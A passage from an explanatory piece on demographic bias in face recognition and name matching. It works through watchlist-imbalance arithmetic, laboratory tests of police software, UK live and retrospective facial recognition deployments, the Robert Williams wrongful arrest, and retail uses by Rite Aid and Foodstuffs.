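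Making software equally accurate for each group does not remove the problem. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* that two groups can have the same false positive identification rate (FPIR) when the software searches for each among its own members, but different rates when it searches for both on a list dominated by one group. In their example, a most-wanted list is made up mainly of men, so a man who is not on it is more likely to be misidentified than a woman is, simply because he has a male face.

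### A list that is nine-tenths one group

Researchers call this the *watchlist imbalance effect*. *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*, by Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, illustrates it with two groups that the software handles equally well. The false match rate is 0.0005 between two members of the same group, in either group, and 0.00001 between members of different groups.

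Put 1,000 people on the list, 900 from the first group and 100 from the second. The exact formula gives:

- first group: 1 − 0.9995^900 × 0.99999^100 = about 36%
- second group: 1 − 0.9995^100 × 0.99999^900 = about 6%

With 500 people from each group on the list, both rates would be about 23%. A one-to-one test, which compares single pairs of photographs, would show no difference between the groups in any of these cases.

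The gap widens if the operator also searches for people from one group more often. If it searches for 900 unlisted people from the first group and 100 from the second, about 327 searches in the first group end in a false positive, compared with about 6 in the second. The first group has nine times the entries and nine times the searches, but 57 times the false positives.

The gap between the two groups can seem to shrink on a very long list. With 10,000 entries in the same proportions, the rates are 99% and 45%, a ratio of about two instead of six. This happens only because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The average search still returns 4.5 wrong people for the first group and 0.6 for the second, the same ratio as on the shorter list.

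All these figures describe the person in the probe image. In a search of stored photographs, where a false match harms somebody on the list, the sum has to run the other way. For one person on the list, the expected number of false matches is:

searches for the person's own group × within-group rate + searches for other groups × cross-group rate

This expression does not depend on the length of the list or on how many other people from the same group are on it. If investigators run 500 probes from each group, each person on the list can expect about 0.26 false matches, whether they belong to the group of 900 or the group of 100. A listed person's risk rises when investigators run more probes from that person's own group.

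The groups as a whole still fare differently. Suppose each has 10,000 members in the population. The first group's 900 listed members then receive about 230 false matches in total, and the second group's 100 receive about 26. That is 23 false matches per 1,000 members of the first group and 2.6 per 1,000 of the second. The rates differ because members of the first group are nine times as likely to be on the list.

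Searches without a threshold follow a different pattern because they return a fixed number of candidates, however weak the resemblance. If most candidates come from the same group as the probe, those returned for a probe from the second group come mainly from only 100 people. Each of those people is returned about nine times as often, per probe from their own group, as each of the 900 in the first group, so belonging to a small minority on the list is a disadvantage in these searches.

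The 900 have a different problem. The best wrong candidate among them will probably be a closer lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research showing that as a list grows, the scores of wrong candidates rise while those of correct ones hardly change. A reviewer checking the results for someone who is not on the list will therefore see wrong faces that are more convincing.

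### Testing the formula on photographs

Drozdowski and colleagues checked the formula against real searches. They used photographs of about 13,000 people from MORPH, an academic collection originally made for research on ageing, after removing twins, duplicates and wrongly labelled images. They compared the faces using ArcFace, an open-source system, at a threshold that gave an overall false match rate of 0.1%.

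False match rates differed between groups from the start. The rate was 0.414% between two women, 0.115% between two men and 0.031% between a woman and a man. It was 0.166% between two dark-skinned people, 0.021% between two light-skinned people and 0.004% between a dark-skinned person and a light-skinned person.

The researchers then built lists of up to 2,000 people in five proportions, from 90% of one group to 90% of the other, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table below gives the FPIR for a list of 1,000. The formula columns use the rates above, and the measured columns show the formula values minus the average gaps the paper reports between prediction and measurement.

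| Make-up of the list | Women, formula | Women, measured | Men, formula | Men, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 98% | 75% | 33% | 23% |
| 75% women | 96% | 72% | 41% | 30% |
| Half and half | 89% | 66% | 52% | 39% |
| 75% men | 72% | 53% | 61% | 46% |
| 90% men | 50% | 39% | 66% | 50% |

On a balanced list, women are more likely than men to be falsely matched, as the one-to-one rates suggest. The gap is wider on a list with more women. On a list that is 90% men, men are more likely to be falsely matched, even though in one-to-one comparisons the software mistakes two different men for the same person less than a third as often as it does two women.

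The rates are far higher than in police use because the threshold was so low. Only the direction of the change carries over to other systems.

The formula overestimated FPIR for both sexes, by as much as 24 percentage points, probably in part because it assumes that comparisons are independent. Some faces resemble many others, so false matches cluster in a few searches. FPIR counts each affected search once, so a hundred false matches in ten searches raise it less than a hundred spread over a hundred searches.

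For light-skinned people, by contrast, the measured rates were higher than predicted. The paper suggests this might be because their initial false match rate was low or because the data happened to include a few lookalikes, and it leaves the question to later research.

Drozdowski and colleagues conclude that the formula predicts the ratio between groups very accurately, even though it gets each group's rate wrong. Their figures for sex support this conclusion, but their figures for skin tone support it less well. For a balanced list of 1,000, the formula puts the dark-skinned rate at about five times the light-skinned rate, but the measured ratio was about two and a half. For a list that was 90% light-skinned, the formula predicted nearly equal rates of about 18%, but the measured rates were about 29% for light-skinned people and 16% for dark-skinned people. The formula is a good guide to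 the direction in which an unbalanced list will shift errors between groups, but the size of the shift still needs to be measured.

Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, found traces of the same effect in MORPH, which held more than twice as many Black women as White women. They measured the distance between the scores for correct matches and the scores for the best wrong match, in units of their typical spread. With ArcFace, the separation was 7.28 for White women and 6.93 for Black women, so Black women seemed closer to being misidentified. When the researchers used the same number of people from each group, with one stored image each, the separation was 6.84 for White women and 6.82 for Black women, so nearly all of the gap between them had come from the make-up of the database. The gap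 between women and men remained.

The same researchers found that blurring the probe image or lowering its resolution eventually makes false positives far more common. Most laboratory tests use clear photographs, so their false positive rates will be too low for searches that start from a poor security camera image.

An unbalanced collection can also mislead an auditor if the developer used it to train the software. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, trained recognition models on varying proportions of men and women. More men in the training data made the models better at recognising men and worse at recognising women. More men on the searched list can have the opposite effect, since each man then has more male lookalikes to be confused with. Developers often split one collection at random into training and test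 sets, so both have the same imbalance. The two effects can then partly cancel, so the audit underestimates the model's bias.

### Software that does not follow the formula

The formula assumes that a search is a series of separate comparisons, with the results sorted afterwards. NIST says most search algorithms work this way but a significant minority do not. Some adjust their scores so that the highest scores for people who are not on the list stay about the same however long the list is. This also reduces the differences between groups. Grother and colleagues found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

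An operator can find out whether a product behaves like this only by running searches against a list and counting the errors, because one-to-one test results don't show it.

The choice of list matters in those tests too. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes the list the agency currently uses to compare search algorithms. NIST groups the roughly 350,000 people on it by sex and region of birth. They include 94,115 women born in East Asia, 27,994 in Eastern Europe and 10,675 in West Africa.

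NIST highlights an FPIR about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. The list has 3.4 times as many East Asian women, so if the formula holds and most false matches are within groups, the gap per comparison is closer to 60 times. NIST also highlights an FPIR 19 times higher for West African women than for Eastern European women. The list has fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so the gap per comparison is about 50 times. The two highlighted figures differ by a factor of ten, almost entirely because the list has more East Asian women than West African women.

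NIST therefore warns that these rates do not generalise to other lists, though they are useful for comparing products on this one. Even after the adjustment, gaps of 50 or 60 times remain, and no choice of list explains them.

### The test of Britain's police database

The National Physical Laboratory avoided this difficulty by using a balanced list when it tested the Cognitec software used by the Police National Database. Most of the list was about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men. The probes came from 401 volunteers, some from acting agencies and others from a police cadet scheme. Because each group had about the same number of entries, differences between groups must come mainly from the software or the photographs.

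At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not on the list returned a false match 0.04% of the time for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their rate is uncertain, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but it is still far too high to be due to chance.

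The gaps between groups depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.85, the false-positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White volunteers, a difference too small for the laboratory to test for statistical significance. At 0.9, there were no false positives, but the software missed 13% of Black volunteers on the list and 9% of White ones.

These rates are for the people in the probes. The laboratory also examined whose photographs the searches returned. It took the top-ranked candidate from each search for an unlisted person and calculated each group's share of these candidates under three assumptions about the make-up of the probes: equal numbers from each group, the proportions in the census for England and Wales, and the proportions among arrests in 2021/22. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.7, with each group's share of those arrests in the last column.

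| Group | Returned, equal probes | Returned, census probes | Returned, arrest probes | Share of arrest probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| Asian men | 19% | 15% | 27% | 7% |
| Black women | 37% | 15% | 9% | 1% |
| Black men | 12% | 5% | 16% | 9% |
| White women | 8% | 33% | 14% | 13% |
| White men | 4% | 16% | 29% | 69% |
| *Searches that return anyone* | 34% | 15% | 13% | |

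Black women are returned most often and White men least often when probes are split equally among groups, but White men are returned most often with arrest probes. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the mix of probes can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

Each group's share of the false matches depends partly on how often police search for its members, but the algorithm is still biased. Black women make up 1% of the arrest probes and 9% of the people returned, while White men make up 69% of the probes and only 29% of the people returned. Police who run few searches for Black women will falsely match few Black women, but each of those searches is still much more likely to go wrong than a search for a White man.

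The exercise also changed only half of the searched pool. The probes followed the census or the arrest figures, but the list stayed balanced throughout, and a real custody database is nothing like balanced. (The laboratory's 2023 study of the Metropolitan Police's software did rescale its results to operational watchlists.)

Changing only the make-up of the list could make the same software look biased against White men. If the list also matched the arrest figures, White men would make up 69% of it instead of 17%, and Black women 1%. A rough calculation can assume that the software follows the formula and only confuses people within the same group. At a threshold of 0.7, the chance that a search for an unlisted White man returns a false match would then rise from 8% to about 30%. For an unlisted Black woman, it would fall from 72% to about 7%.

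If the FPIR for Black women fell because the database held fewer of them, a Black woman whose photograph remained in it would be no safer. Her risk of a false match depends on how many probes show Black women and how readily the software confuses her with them. A low FPIR for her group could therefore hide her risk.

Better software can remove most of the problem, at least when the operator sets a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the product the Home Office has chosen for its new matching service. With the same photographs and a suitable threshold, the software found every volunteer on the list and returned nobody in searches for those who were not. If there are no false matches, they cannot fall unfairly on some groups, whatever the make-up of the pool. But the photographs were mostly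 of good quality, and the Police National Database is about a hundred times longer than the test list, so each probe has many more chances of a false match.

Without a threshold, using the better product made little difference to the racial mix of the top-ranked candidates. With census probes, White people made up 69% of those candidates with the Idemia software and 66% with Cognitec's, and Black people made up 10% with both. The mix of probes largely determines which group the top candidate comes from.

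### Changing the list or the software

Drozdowski and colleagues suggest balancing a lopsided list by adding artificial faces. In their two-group example, the operator would add 800 artificial members of the second group to the 100 real ones. This would raise the second group's FPIR from 6% to match the first group's, which would stay at about 37%. If the operator ignored matches with artificial faces, the second group's rate would fall back to 6% and the inequality would return.

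They also suggest varying the threshold according to the groups being compared. To bring the first group down to 6%, the operator would have to cut its within-group false match rate to about an eighth of its former level, and would then miss more of the wanted people in that group. The software would also need a group label for each face. Most systems use one fixed threshold because, as NIST notes, they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the probe.

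A more direct remedy is to stop the software from relying on features that cluster by race and gender. Vemury and colleagues identified these features in ArcFace's face data and removed them. All five of their fairness measures improved for both versions of ArcFace they tested, including on people whose photographs were not used to identify the features.

Removing those features reduces accuracy somewhat, because they also help distinguish people. In the earlier study of commercial products, Howard and colleagues found that the best algorithm still separated matches from non-matches better without those features than any other algorithm with them.

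Removing the clustered features could also help human reviewers. Vemury and colleagues cite research in which people checking face recognition results made errors 50% to 60% of the time, and they argue that the job is harder when every candidate has the same race and gender as the probe. After they removed the features, some searches returned a more varied set of faces, which should be easier to rule out, but others returned a different set of similar faces.

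An operator can also shorten the list, which needs no new software. If the police in the two-group example removed half of the first group's 900 entries, that group's FPIR would fall from 36% to 20%, and the second group's would fall slightly as well. But the system could no longer identify the 450 people removed. Whether to keep an entry therefore depends on how much the police need to find that person.

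## Face recognition in streets, police inquiries and shops

To work out how false matches divide between groups, an analyst needs to know who passes the camera and who is on the watchlist. Police forces and shops rarely publish either, and mostly publish counts of faces, alerts and arrests. Critics and defenders then draw conclusions about bias from numbers as small as ten.

### Ten false alerts in London

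Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live cameras. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, the force's press release for its annual report, attributes 962 arrests to the deployments and reports that ten people were wrongly flagged. It does not give their ethnicity, but the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten were Black.

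Ten false alerts in three million faces is about a ninth of the rate for the first eight months of 2024, when the force mostly used a lower threshold. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, reports 2,077 alerts from the year's 203 deployments, so more than 99% of alerts were correct.

The figure of eight out of ten has several possible explanations. The cameras may have stood where much of the crowd was Black. The watchlist may have held many Black people, which would give Black passers-by more potential lookalikes. The software may confuse Black faces more easily than others. The figure may also be due to chance.

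How surprising the count is depends on what share of the three million faces belonged to Black people. Nobody knows that share, so the table uses several possible values. The second column gives the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would fall on Black people if every innocent passer-by ran the same risk. The third assumes that 80% is the true share of false alerts falling on Black people and gives the difference in risk needed to produce it.

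| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of 8 or more out of 10 at equal risk | Risk to a Black passer-by compared with others, if 80% is the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% (their share of London's residents) | 1 in 260,000 | 26 times |
| 40% | 1% | 6 times |
| 50% | 5% | 4 times |
| 60% | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 80% | 68% | equal |

The count therefore shows little more than that the crowd differed in makeup from London as a whole, that people in it faced unequal risks, or both. The force says the imbalance is "not statistically significant" and rests on a very small sample. At the usual 5% level, the imbalance would be significant unless Black people made up at least 44% of the faces, or 49% under a one-sided test for an excess. Because the system deletes unmatched faces at once, a figure for the crowd's makeup would have to come from a headcount on the street or an estimate based on who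 lives nearby.

The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) summarises research by Garbett, a Green member of the assembly. She found that more than half of the face recognition deployments in 2024 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the London average, including Thornton Heath in Croydon (40%), Northumberland Park in Haringey (36%) and Deptford High Street in Lewisham (34%). According to an earlier London Assembly release, there were 180 deployments that year, compared with 32 in the previous four years together.

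This is decent but rough evidence of unequal exposure. It counts deployments, so a quiet afternoon has the same weight as a busy one, and it describes residents, who may not resemble the people walking past. It also explains less about the ten false alerts than one might expect. Even if every camera had been in Thornton Heath and the crowd had matched the residents, a result of eight or more out of ten would have had a 1% chance of occurring.

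The makeup of the watchlist could explain some of that gap. Suppose the crowd were 40% Black, 40% White and 20% Asian, and the list 50% Black, 35% White and 15% Asian. If the software only confused people within the same group, and did so at the same rate in each group, Black people would receive 54% of the false alerts. They would then receive at least eight out of ten false alerts about 9% of the time. These invented proportions show how two moderate imbalances can make a suspicious count ordinary without any fault in the software.

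The force says it sends the cameras where crime is higher. The local news site South West Londoner reports that the annual report also attributes the demographic imbalance in alerts to the choice of locations, though the site's reporters say that arrests do not follow the distribution of offences. If the force's explanation is right, some groups are more exposed to the cameras than others. A low error rate doesn't help to decide whether the crime figures justify that inequality.

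### What happened to the people flagged

Officers did not stop four of the ten people the software wrongly flagged, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Shaun Thompson's encounter in February 2024 lasted 30 minutes, according to South West Londoner. Six short conversations in a year are a small burden for a city of about nine million, however unevenly that burden is spread.

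Correct alerts affected far more people than false ones. There were 2,067 correct alerts and 962 arrests, so more than half of the alerts apparently ended without an arrest. Some of those were checks on people under court conditions. At the Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders over two days in August 2025 and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 stops were nearly three times the number of false alerts across London in the whole year.

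These stops may be good policing. But the 2,067 correct alerts would reveal more about any unequal treatment than the ten errors, because there are enough correct alerts to compare the ethnic makeup of the people flagged with that of the list and the crowd.

Two later trials each reported one false match but led to very different numbers of arrests. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to street furniture such as lampposts for six months. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* adds that the force counted one false alert, though it had not released its full evaluation. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that London's rail police scanned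 more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology.

The false positive rate was about one in half a million in both places. The difference in arrests probably has more to do with how many listed people passed by, and why police had listed them, than with the software. A buyer who saw only the false positive rates would think the two trials were equally successful.

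More data would help show whether the imbalance among the ten false alerts was due to chance. If a second year had twenty false alerts and 80% again involved Black people, the probability of a share at least that high in a half-Black crowd where everyone faced equal risk would fall from 5% to under 1%. The force told Statewatch it would publish its next annual report, with information on Croydon, around October 2026.

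### Better recognition of Black people in Essex

Essex Police began using live face recognition cameras regularly in August 2024, but later stopped because of a study it had commissioned. The force's early results had shown no sign of a problem. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports that over 38 deployments up to February 2025, the software scanned 383,356 faces and raised 61 alerts, one of which was wrong.

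A record like that contains almost nothing about the people the software failed to recognise. To measure those failures, researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. They knew which actors were on the watchlist, so they could count the misses. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised about half of the participants on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than participants from other ethnic groups.

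This inequality affects people the police are looking for. It does not raise the risk for an innocent Black person who is not on the list. If a Black man and a White man are both wanted and both walk through Chelmsford, the Black man is more likely to be stopped, even if they have done the same thing. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, thought this warranted further investigation.

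A system that finds one group's offenders more often will produce unequal arrests from equal offending. This is true even if, as seems fair, wanted people have no right to slip past a camera and the remedy is to catch more of the White ones. Essex also puts missing people on its watchlists, and there Black men have the advantage, because the software is more likely to find a missing Black man than a missing White one.

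False alerts in the study were very rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of all participants. If everyone had been at equal risk, there would have been about a 4% chance that four or more of the six would be Black. The Cambridge researchers called the result "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Six cases are too few to estimate the size of any gap, so this finding is less firm than the one about recognition.

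### The second Essex study

The second study, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), tested the same company's software on different footage. The video came from five Metropolitan Police deployments in 2022, in which 401 volunteers were each asked to walk past the cameras ten times. At a threshold of 55 on the software's own scale, it recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time. With a watchlist of 18,000, it wrongly flagged about 1 in 5,700 passes by people who were not on the list.

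Recognition was again highest for Black men, at 94%, and lowest for White men, at 86%. The system therefore missed listed White men 14 times in 100 and listed Black men 6 times in 100, a difference the laboratory did not find statistically significant. Recognition varied slightly more by site than by demographic group, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, and that difference was significant.

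The two studies found a recognition gap in the same direction, but their results differ on whether chance could explain it. The conditions in Chelmsford may have contributed, because software that misses half of the people it is looking for can show a larger gap between groups than software that finds nearly nine in ten.

The laboratory judged the system's false alerts equitable at a threshold of 55 but inequitable at 50. At 55, even with a test list of 180,000 images, only three volunteers triggered a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. At 50, the differences between groups were statistically significant, and with a list of 18,000 the worst-affected group's false-alert rate was above 1 in 1,000, the limit that national police guidance suggests for most deployments.

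The three errors at a threshold of 55 are too few to show whether error rates differ between groups. The higher threshold clearly reduces errors for everyone, which is worthwhile whether or not the remaining errors fall evenly.

The laboratory also points to people who are on the watchlist but nowhere near the camera, a group that discussions of live cameras usually overlook. After a false alert, the passer-by still has to deal with the officer, but the listed person could also be wrongly logged as having been there.

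### What Essex Police did next

Essex Police had paused its cameras after the Cambridge study. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, the data protection regulator, made the pause public. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* describes how the force decided to resume. The force asked the supplier to improve the software, consulted a local data ethics committee, and took advice from Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser. Taylor recommended against setting the match threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, and against setting it above 55 because the cameras would miss too many dangerous people. The force chose 55.

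Two parts of Essex Police's reasoning are weak. The force says that neither study found the software disproportionately misidentifying people, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge comment on the four out of six, or with the laboratory's results at 50. It also says that a review of past deployments found no disparity "following an alert, intervention, or arrest". But the main concern was about people the cameras fail to recognise, and a review that starts from alerts cannot find them because they never generate one.

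The force also does not normally record the demographic make-up of its watchlists. It says it fills them from crime data and intelligence, without regard to personal characteristics. But a list can be unbalanced without anyone intending it, and the laboratory warns in its report that the make-up of the list can affect which groups receive false alerts. Both studies used test lists, so Essex cannot say whether the results apply to its own streets without knowing the make-up of its real lists.

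### Scans that an officer chooses to make

A camera on a van scans whoever walks by. With officer-initiated facial recognition, a police officer photographs one person with a phone, and the software searches custody photographs and other databases for that face. The scanned population therefore consists only of people whom officers chose to photograph.

In November 2026 the Guardian published South Wales Police's figures for 2025, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained under freedom of information law. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the area's residents and 11% of the people arrested there.

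The total was only 271 people, 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. About 65 (24%) were from ethnic minorities, compared with the 19 expected from their share of the population and the 30 expected from their share of arrests (11%). With so few scans, the true long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 29%, but if it were 11%, even a sample this small would almost never reach 24% by chance. The sample is therefore large enough to show a gap of this size, unlike London's ten false alerts.

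People from ethnic minorities were scanned at about four times the rate of everyone else per resident, and about two and a half times the rate per arrest. Arrests are the closer comparison because most scans were of people suspected of crimes. But the police also decide whom to arrest, so any bias against them in those decisions would make the scans look more proportionate. About one in ten scans was of a suspected missing person rather than a crime suspect, and officers used the tool about once a fortnight to identify somebody who had died.

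The force accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality", and said that the number of searches was small and that each one depended on the circumstances officers faced. Even if officers had a sound reason for every scan, the total could still be lopsided, for example because they stop more people from minorities or find it harder to establish who those people are. The published totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations from prejudice.

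The inequality here is in whose faces officers scan by phone. When the software found a match, officers made an arrest in 48% of cases and took no further action in a third, but the figures do not include the number of wrong matches.

It also affected few people in 2025, well under one in a thousand of the area's ethnic minority residents, but that could change quickly. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 Metropolitan Police officers are now trying out the same kind of scan in London.

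### From a search result to an arrest

Investigators far more often use searches that start from a picture of an unknown suspect. British police ran 291,341 of them in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's account of findings by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. A search can return faces even when the offender is not in the database, so the 74% is not a success rate.

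The inspectorate published its report on these searches in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) describes failures at almost every stage. Some users submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Some investigators didn't know that a result is only intelligence, which they must back up with other inquiries before acting. Some made too few inquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

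If each of last year's searches covered the whole national database, the software compared every face in it with about 291,000 probe images. In that case, people whose photographs should have been deleted were exposed to all of those comparisons for no lawful reason.

The inspectors also found that the algorithm is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Ministers had asked them to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. CaraComp reports that police do not always log their searches, which makes this hard to establish. A false match could make someone a suspect without appearing in the records an inspector would need.

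In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police compared a still from the shop's security video with a database of tens of millions of photographs, including driving licence photographs. The software returned 243 candidates, and an old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, ranked ninth. An analyst judged it the best match and sent it to the Detroit police.

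A detective then showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams, and police used that identification to obtain a warrant. In January 2020 they arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. At the time of the theft, he had been driving home from work and had posted a video from his car on Instagram.

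The software, the analyst and the contractor all compared the same poor video with a photograph of the same man, so their three identifications were not independent. The software had chosen Williams from millions of people because he resembled the figure in the video, so a person who compared the two was likely to see the resemblance as well. Corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone record or a work rota. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its officers would no longer make arrests based only on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

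Williams was in the searched database because he had once held a driving licence. Alvi Choudhury, the man arrested over a burglary 100 miles away, was in the British database because police had arrested him before. A custody database concentrates the risk of a false match on groups that police arrest more often, including people they later release without charge. Searching licence photos spreads that risk more evenly but exposes nearly every adult to it.

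British law gives little guidance on this choice. The inspectors found no comprehensive statutory framework for the technology. A week before their report came out, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new legislation and an independent watchdog. According to Bot Mutiny, the watchdog will be able to stop police forces that break the rules from using the technology.

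### Who goes on a shop's list

Shops make the same choices as the police, but with fewer constraints. A police watchlist mostly contains people named by a court or in an investigation, while a shop can list anyone its staff suspect.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its American shops between 2012 and 2020. In a complaint filed in December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had listed tens of thousands of people it connected with shoplifting or other trouble, and had encouraged security staff to add as many as they could. Many of the pictures were poor, and they came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the software matched a customer, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. They stopped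 and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

According to the complaint, about 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. A shop in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have face recognition as a shop where White people were the largest group. Even if the software had been perfect, Rite Aid would have scrutinised customers in those other areas far more.

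The Commission alleged that false matches were also more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in shops in mainly White areas. The two disadvantages multiply. If the false positive rate in those areas had been twice as high, for instance, the average shop there would have produced about twelve times as many false alerts, given equal numbers of customers.

One bad entry could also set off alerts across the country. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single picture, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches, so it had no way to notice the pattern. The company disputed the allegations but settled the case, accepting a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

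Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, ran a much more restrained trial in 25 shops from February to September 2024. The country's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, monitored it and published an inquiry report in June 2025. Each shop kept its own list, so an entry in one could not set off an alert in another. The lists were for people whose behaviour had been seriously harmful, particularly if violent, and staff were not allowed to add children or people they thought vulnerable. Two trained employees had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it.

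The system scanned 225,972,004 faces and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 and did not confirm 534, or 31%. The unconfirmed alerts amount to about 1 in 420,000 scans, a lower rate than the Metropolitan Police's, but the two rates are not comparable because the shops' system counted the same shopper many times. It made roughly 42,000 scans per shop per day, far more than the number of people who visit a supermarket. The false alert rate per visit must have been considerably higher, and only that rate would be comparable with the risk of walking past a police van once.

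Human review caught most of the unconfirmed alerts, but not every mistake. In April 2024, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua mistook Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, for someone the shop had banned, and Foodstuffs blamed human error. The Commissioner concluded that the trial complied with privacy law because its safeguards had reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one. He remained concerned about bias because the software came from overseas and its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, including Māori and Pacific people.

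## Matching names against watchlists and citizenship records

Two strangers can have exactly the same name, so software that matches names will confuse some people however well it compares spellings. People with common names bear most of those errors. Credit agencies use such software to look for customers on sanctions lists, and American election offices use it to look for people who have registered twice. When officials check voters' citizenship, mistaken matches matter less than outdated records about people the software has correctly identified.

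### How software compares names

The software first standardises every name by removing accents, hyphens and titles, and it may also replace nicknames so that "Bob" and "Robert" match. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) used commercial software to standardise first names this way in *One Person, One Vote*, a study of American voter records.

The next step is to compare the names. Exact matching misses anyone whose name a clerk has misspelled, so many systems use fuzzy matching, which accepts names that are close enough. A common measure of closeness is the smallest number of letters you have to add, remove or change to turn one spelling into the other. That number is one for "Smith" and "Smyth" and three for "Mohamed" and "Muhammad".

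Fuzzy comparison finds more of the people on the list but also flags more people who aren't on it. Suppose clerks spell a name in five ways, and each spelling belongs to ten scanned people and one listed person. An exact comparison produces 5 × 10 = 50 matching pairs. Treating the five spellings as one name matches all 50 scanned people with all 5 listed people, which produces 50 × 5 = 250 pairs. Names from another alphabet often have several spellings in English, so the people who have them tend to get the most additional false matches.

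Finally, the software compares other fields, such as date of birth, middle name or part of a social security number. Each matching field raises the score, and fields that rarely match between strangers raise it more. If the total passes the threshold, the software raises a flag.

### The arithmetic of shared names

For any one name, the number of false matches to expect is:

expected coincidental matches = listed people with the name × scanned people with the name × chance that the other fields agree

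The first two numbers multiply because the software compares every scanned person with every listed person. If 3 listed people share a name with 2,000 scanned people who are not on the list, there are 6,000 pairs. If the software looks only at names, the last factor is 1 and all 6,000 pairs match. If it also requires the same date of birth, and birth dates are spread evenly over 55 years, about 1 in 20,000 pairs of strangers will share one, so the expected number of matches falls to 0.3. The total is the sum of the results for every name, much as the formula for faces adds up demographic groups.

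Communities whose members share a small number of names do badly under this formula. The invented figures below describe two communities of equal size with equal numbers of people on a watchlist. No name occurs in both communities, every name within a community is equally common, and nobody scanned is on the list.

| | Many names | Few names |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Different full names | 50,000 | 2,000 |
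| Scanned people per name | 2 | 50 |
| People on the watchlist | 100 | 100 |
| False matches on name alone | 200 | 5,000 |
| False matches on name and date of birth | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Each listed person shares a name with 2 scanned people in the first community and with 50 in the second. The second community therefore has 25 times as many false matches, although the software applies the same rule to everyone. Requiring the date of birth to match as well leaves the ratio at 25 but makes false matches very rare in both communities. Real names are less evenly spread than in this example, and a few very common ones can produce most of a community's matches.

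A date of birth helps distinguish people with the same name only if it is real. If an agency enters 1 January for everyone without a birth certificate, two such people with the same name will have matching dates of birth whenever they share a birth year, which happens about once in 55 times. Goel and colleagues found that 14% of vote records from the 2012 US presidential election listed a birthday on the first of a month, about four times the expected share. Election officials sometimes use those dates as placeholders.

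### A credit agency that compared only names

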